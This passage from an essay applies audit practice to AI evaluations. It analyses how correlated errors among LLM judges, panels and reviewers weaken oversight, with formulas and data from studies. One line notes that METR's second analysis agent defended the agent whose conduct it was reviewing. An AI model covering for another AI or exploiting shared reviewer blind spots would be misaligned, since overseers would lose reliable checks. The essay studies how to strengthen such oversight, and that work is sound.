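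When a test measures a dangerous capability, the developer benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to look for the software or extra computing power that would raise it. An auditor who copies the developer's settings could therefore confirm a score that someone determined to misuse the model would easily beat. This gives auditors good reason to run the test at more than one level of effort.

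Some differences are only noise. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) repeated a test of factual knowledge ten times on a sample of models, and each model's score had a standard deviation below 0.005. An auditor can't expect such stability from a smaller test. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and each comes from n questions, then:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

For 18% and 31% on 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 13 points is very unlikely to be chance, while a gap of five points could plausibly be. The formula treats the two sets of questions as separate random samples. When both runs use the same questions, the real uncertainty is usually smaller, and the auditor can estimate it from the three repeat runs.

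### Developer-chosen inputs and unrepeatable claims

Most of the procedure depends on access that only the developer can grant. A test of weapons knowledge may need a version of the model without its usual refusals, which few companies would give to outsiders. Cost is a minor problem for 300 questions but could be a serious one for a test in which agents work for days.

The developer also supplies many of the inputs, and a blind reviewer can't correct for a selection that somebody else made. If the developer ran the test five times and handed over only the run with the lowest score, re-marking that run perfectly wouldn't reveal the other four. In the cryptocurrency system that Chaughule and colleagues tested, the risk score shaped the evidence even after they hid the score from the judge. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to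 test the company's controls over it. For transcripts, that means matching the files against records the test team doesn't control, such as the bill for computing time.

An auditor can't test some claims by repeating the work behind them. The Hugging Face attack happened once. Nobody outside the company can retrain a large model to see whether removing the biology papers lowered its score. A statement that a model "poses little risk" is a forecast. In such cases the auditor can still repeat the analysis, for instance by having a new session reconstruct the attack from the original logs. AS 2501 also lets auditors of estimates use later events as evidence, and AI auditors could do the same. If a developer claimed in March that its safeguards would stop nearly all dangerous requests, the auditor could check in September how many got through. This evidence would come after people had relied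 on the claim, but it could improve the next review.

### Testing everything instead of a sample

Human auditors test samples largely because labour is expensive. AS 1105 allows them to test every item instead, for example when they can automate a procedure effectively and apply it to the whole population. Re-marking transcripts looks like such a procedure.

The gain is largest for rare faults. If three of the 300 transcripts contain a fault, an auditor who reads 30 at random has only a 27% chance of finding one, even if they recognise every fault they read. A model that reads all 300 and recognises each fault 80% of the time has a 99% chance of finding at least one, if its misses are unrelated. If it misses all three or none, because it either understands this kind of fault or doesn't, the chance falls to 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model would also flag about 15 sound transcripts,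 which a person could check in an afternoon.

Studies disagree about how capable the judging model must be. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the judge had a reference answer and any published criteria, its intelligence made no real difference, and one judge was as reliable as a panel. Han and colleagues found a large difference between models. Given the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.98, but the much smaller Qwen3-14B reached only 0.67 and accepted 10% of the wrong answers. Their questions required the judge to apply numerical tolerances, which small models may find harder. An auditor can test a small model by having it mark a few dozen answers that a specialist has already marked.

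Models probably have their best chance of outdoing human auditors when re-performing work against a checked answer key. They can mark every transcript, start without knowing the developer's answer, and repeat the work a week later for a similar price. This advantage shrinks without a sound key, because a model that can't solve the problem has to guess, and marking more answers doesn't make its guesses more accurate. Writing new questions about biological weapons and deciding what counts as a fair test still require scarce specialists, whom an audit firm could pay with the money it saves on marking.

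## Second reviewers, panels and review hierarchies

Repeating an audit procedure costs about as much as doing it the first time, so audit firms mostly rely on review, in which another auditor checks the workpapers for mistakes. The reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first auditor missed. This is hard with language models, because they often make mistakes on the same cases even when different companies built them.

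### The audit hierarchy

A large audit team usually has four ranks, and someone outside the team also checks the work. The table applies these five roles to the weapons test, in which the search tool crashed in 126 of the 300 runs.

| Level | Job | What this level should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff auditor | Carries out procedures and writes the workpapers | Slips in their own work |
| Senior | Supervises the staff and checks their workpapers in detail | Mechanical errors, such as copying 126 crashes as 162 |
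| Manager | Runs the audit from day to day and reviews the senior's work | Conceptual errors, such as treating an empty answer as missing knowledge |
| Partner | Takes responsibility for the conclusion and signs the report | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |
| Engagement quality reviewer | Evaluates the team's main judgments from outside the team | A serious risk that the whole team handled badly |

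Review takes up a lot of time. Managers spend more than half of theirs on it, according to Bamber and Ramsay, in *Workpaper Reviews*.

The engagement quality reviewer must discuss the team's significant judgments with the partner, read the relevant workpapers and approve the report before the firm issues it. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) explains that anyone who led either of the client's previous two audits can't take the role. The reviewer also can't make decisions for the team. In one enforcement case, a reviewer had carried out some of the audit procedures and so was partly reviewing their own work.

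### What different ranks find

In *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, Harding and Trotman (1999) had auditors look for errors in a hypothetical set of workpapers. Seniors were better at identifying conceptual errors, and staff auditors at identifying mechanical ones. Ramsay (1994) had found a similar difference between managers and seniors, with managers taking the more conceptual view.

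When Harding and Trotman combined auditors into pairs, a senior and a less experienced staff auditor did better than two seniors, because the staff auditor noticed different things from the senior.

Firms could try to produce this variety by telling each rank what to look for, as the professional literature advises. But Bamber and Ramsay report that specialised reviews didn't improve efficiency, and Bamber and Ramsay (1997) note in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* that many firms have each rank review everything. The useful differences may therefore come from what reviewers know rather than from their instructions. If so, telling two copies of one model to act as "senior" and "manager" would help little. However, a result about efficiency is only weak evidence about accuracy.

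Review misses many errors even when it involves several ranks. In experiments with planted errors, reviewers rarely find more than half. They are also overconfident in their judgments of errors, and *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found no difference in overconfidence between staff and seniors.

### Familiar colleagues and approved files

A reviewer's opinion of a colleague can influence their opinion of the colleague's work. Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, tested this with real teams. Each manager assessed memos by two of their own seniors, one the firm considered outstanding and one it considered average. The managers assessed the memos twice and saw the seniors' names only the first time.

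Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos more highly only when they could see the names. Outstanding managers showed no such effect. The named version always came first, so rereading may have changed some ratings, but that doesn't explain why the two groups of managers differed.

A language model starting a new session has no history with a colleague. But a prompt saying that a highly rated model wrote the draft could affect its review in a similar way, as claimed authorship did in Germani and Spitale's experiment. The auditor can easily leave the drafting model's name out of the prompt.

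Engagement quality reviewers don't have to supervise the audit team, yet they often miss the same problems the team misses. In 2022, 42% of the firms that the PCAOB inspected received at least one criticism of these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, 82% of the written criticisms involved reviewers who missed a deficiency that inspectors later found.

Regulators have punished some reviewers personally. Kozloski, Messier and Kochetova-Kozloski (2010), in *An Analysis of SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Against Engagement Quality Reviewers*, identified 28 such cases since 1993. Twenty-three involved a lack of due care. In 22 of those 23, the reviewer lacked professional scepticism, and in 20 the reviewer relied too much on what management said.

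Regulators pursue the worst failures, so these cases can't show how often reviews go wrong. They suggest why someone outside the team can repeat the team's mistake. The reviewer reads workpapers that contain management's account and talks to people who have already accepted it. Two different language models are in much the same position when they read the same summary from a developer. METR's second analysis agent was too when it defended the agent whose conduct it was reviewing.

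### Inspection results

PCAOB inspectors provide a further check after the audit is over. Their most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it issued the report. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits. The table shows the share with such a deficiency, as reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

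| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms, including those four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Nearly all of the deficient audits had passed every level of review. The deficiency rates therefore reflect failures of the whole hierarchy, but they leave out the mistakes it caught, so they can't be used to measure how much review helps. The audits that inspectors choose also may not be representative. PCAOB (2026), which reports deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits, notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

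The sharp improvement at the largest firms has attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that their earlier trend would have led to a 2025 rate of 14% to 17%, rather than 8%. It suggests that political pressure may have made the PCAOB more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

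Similarly, if a second model reviews the first model's work and starts finding fewer mistakes, the first may have improved, or the second may have become worse at detecting them.

### The chance that both reviewers miss a defect

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of defects. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss p × p of the defects. If their misses have a correlation of r, then:

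share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same defects. With p = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of misses | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.16 | 6.6% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of 80%.

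The earlier example of 1,000 AI systems assumed that two reviewers who never saw each other's work made unrelated mistakes. A system had a 3.6% chance of a serious defect after one clean verdict and a 1.2% chance after two. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.39, and so do their false alarms, the second clean verdict lowers the chance only to 2.2%. A regulator who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the remaining risk by almost half.

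All of this assumes that a file fails if either reviewer objects, a rule that also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound files, again with a correlation of 0.39, then 15.5% of sound files fail.

An auditor could reduce false alarms by requiring both reviewers to object, but at p = 0.2 and r = 0.39 the pair would then miss about 30% of defects, compared with 20% for one reviewer. A second reviewer who can clear a file can therefore make the audit worse, even if it is as skilled as the first. It is safer to let the second reviewer add objections and have a person decide whether to dismiss any.

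### How often models fail together

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

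Kohli turned the average into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The result hardly changed with different prompts, different randomness settings or step-by-step reasoning.

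*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) confirmed the pattern with a much larger panel. On three tasks of this kind, its 32 models gave between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. The panel reproduced the way people's answers divided between the options about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

These are tests of everyday language, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the correlation could be higher or lower on agent transcripts. The 0.39 figure also covers every kind of mistake, whereas the formula for missed defects needs the correlation on defective files alone. It gives auditors a reason to measure the correlation on files with known defects, but they should not treat it as a constant.

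Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

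This matters when an auditor compares results instead of just counting votes. Suppose two models each recompute a figure and both get it wrong. The auditor will know to check the figure if their answers differ, but matching answers will seem to confirm the wrong figure.

Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. They estimate that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

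The link between accuracy and shared errors may look worse than it is. Strong models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors is on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key. But two strong reviewers would still tend to make the same errors, and an auditor most needs a second opinion when a file is misleading.

### Judging a close relative

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own work or that of closely related models. It could arise because the judge rates a familiar style more highly, or because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

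Kim and colleagues found evidence that language models share mistakes. They had one model judge the others by using its own answers as the answer key, as an auditor might do without a reliable key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. In several cases, it overrated models from its own developer the most. The answers were multiple-choice, so the judge had no writing style to recognise.

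Hiding the author's name wouldn't correct this error. A judge from another developer might reduce it, and a checked answer key would remove it.

The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong when they would have answered differently. This is unfair to the better model on most tests, but on the weapons test it would make that model look safer. A reviewer that has no answer key and knows less biology than the model under review would lower the model's score, possibly below the threshold for extra safeguards.

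### Panels

A panel takes a vote among several judges. The table compares panels with their best single member, using Kohli's three tasks and the questions on Colombian law.

| Task | Models | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
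| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison with the best member is a little unfair to panels, because an auditor without an answer key doesn't know which member that is. On the first task, the nine models' average accuracy was 67.5%, and the panel beat that by 4.5 percentage points. This fits a 2024 experiment by Verga and colleagues, described by Kohli, in which panels of small, varied models did better than a single large judge. A panel protects against choosing a poor judge, but an auditor who has tested the judges on known cases may do better with the best one.

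More complicated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli calculates that the nine judges would have reached about 94% accuracy on the first task, instead of 72%, if their errors had been independent. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors on any task, even when they could use the correct answers.

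A vote can reduce a bias only when the judges have different biases. Kohli's nine models shared a bias towards calling sentences contradictory. This bias accounted for about half of the errors on items that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were "contradiction".

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent judges of similar skill would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

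Auditors can improve a panel by choosing members that make different errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, swapping models from the top six for models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the panels' errors became more varied. The gain was small, but weaker models improved the panels, as staff auditors improved Harding and Trotman's pairs.

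### Debate

Voting discards the correct answer when only a minority of models gives it. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. If the models discussed their answers, a model with the right answer might persuade the others by pointing to the relevant statute.

Models may give way to each other without a good reason. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones after reading that an expert disagreed. If two equally accurate judges disagreed on 100 yes-or-no questions, each would be right on about 50. If each then changed its verdicts at the same rates as Claude, it would correct about 15 wrong verdicts and abandon about nine right ones.

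That would be a modest gain on disputed cases, but the note contained no argument, so this is only a rough guide to how a real debate would go. A debate could help more if it included persuasive evidence, or do harm if a judge were confident but mistaken.

Debate also has no obvious way to correct an error that every participant shares, because none of them will dispute it. Agreement at the end of a discussion is not independent confirmation either. An auditor should record each model's verdict before that model reads the others' verdicts, for the same reason that Wilks's auditors did better when they learned the partner's view late.

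### Four kinds of second reviewer

An auditor who already has one language-model reviewer could run the same model again, add a different model, add a stronger one, or have a person check a sample. The table estimates what share of defects each pair of reviewers would miss if the first misses 20%. The figures are illustrative and rest on the assumptions in the middle column.

| Second reviewer | Assumptions | Defects that both miss |
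|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | Misses 20%, correlation 0.9 | 18.4% |
| Different model of equal skill | Misses 20%, correlation 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Stronger model | Misses 10%, correlation between 0.39 and 0.6 | 6.7% to 9.2% |
| Person who checks 10% of the cleared files | Misses 20% of defects in those files, correlation 0 | 18.4% |

Running the same model again mostly removes random variation. The assumed correlation of 0.9 is consistent with Han and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude repeated at least 97% of its verdicts. A second run is more useful if the model gets different material, such as the logs without the developer's explanation, although it will have the same gaps in its knowledge.

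A different model is usually a better choice than a second run. How much it helps depends on which model the auditor picks, since the correlations in Kohli's panel would leave between 6.6% and 13.6% of defects undetected. To choose, the auditor can have the first reviewer and each candidate review a few dozen files with known defects, then count the defects that both miss. If two candidates catch the same number of defects, the better choice is the one that catches more of those the first reviewer missed.

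A stronger model helps mainly because it misses less by itself. When the reviewers' misses have unequal rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

At a correlation of 0.6, the pair in the table misses 9.2%, only slightly less than the 10% the stronger model misses alone. In that case, the auditor might as well use the stronger model for the whole review and spend the rest of the budget on a human reviewer.

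Having a person check one file in ten is useful mainly for estimating how often the model fails and finding out why, because the person sees too few files to catch many defects directly. If the person finds that the model treats crashed searches as wrong answers, the auditor can correct the instructions and rerun all the files, which could remove far more errors than the sample contained. People may also notice things that models overlook, such as the changed clock that o4-mini missed.

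Model judges can reduce the number of cases that people need to check. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the amount of human-checked data needed by more than half.

An auditor who sends people the files on which models disagree should also send them a random sample of the files on which every model agreed, because models can agree on a wrong answer. In Kohli's first task, the panel's answer was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. People who checked every item with any disagreement would have read 681 items and could have found 251 of those errors. The other 29 were among the unanimous verdicts.

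### Whether human auditors are more independent

Human auditors are not independent of each other either. They study similar exam material, use the same firm manuals and read the same client file. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. If shared training makes two language models poor checks on each other, the same could be true of two auditors.

The objection is right that nobody should assume zero correlation for human reviewers. The reviewers in the enforcement cases repeated the audit teams' mistakes, and inspectors still find serious deficiencies in audits that passed every level of review. The zero in the last row of the table is also optimistic, because a person who reads the developer's summary could accept the same explanation as the model.

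But people probably differ from one another more than current models do. On Kohli's three tasks, human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. However, the annotators weren't auditors. The comparison also favours people because the most common human answer counted as correct, so a mistake that most people shared would not have counted as an error.

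Auditors also have different experience. A manager may recognise a problem from another client, and a staff auditor may have seen someone hesitate over a question. Two sessions of one model have the same training and, beyond that, know only what is in their prompts. An auditor can give them different documents, but has to decide in advance which differences might matter.

Audit firms that use the same popular model could also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. This shows how much different models' rankings overlap, but it doesn't measure error, because some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any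 sensible employer would reject. If audit firms relied on similar models, a developer that changed auditors might get the same mistaken verdict again, and its regulator might take the second verdict as confirmation of the first.

To compare people with models, researchers could give practising auditors and several language models the same files with known defects, then calculate r for pairs of auditors, pairs of models, and mixed pairs of one auditor and one model. The mixed pairs would be most useful to an audit firm because they would show how much a human reviewer adds after a model has read the file.
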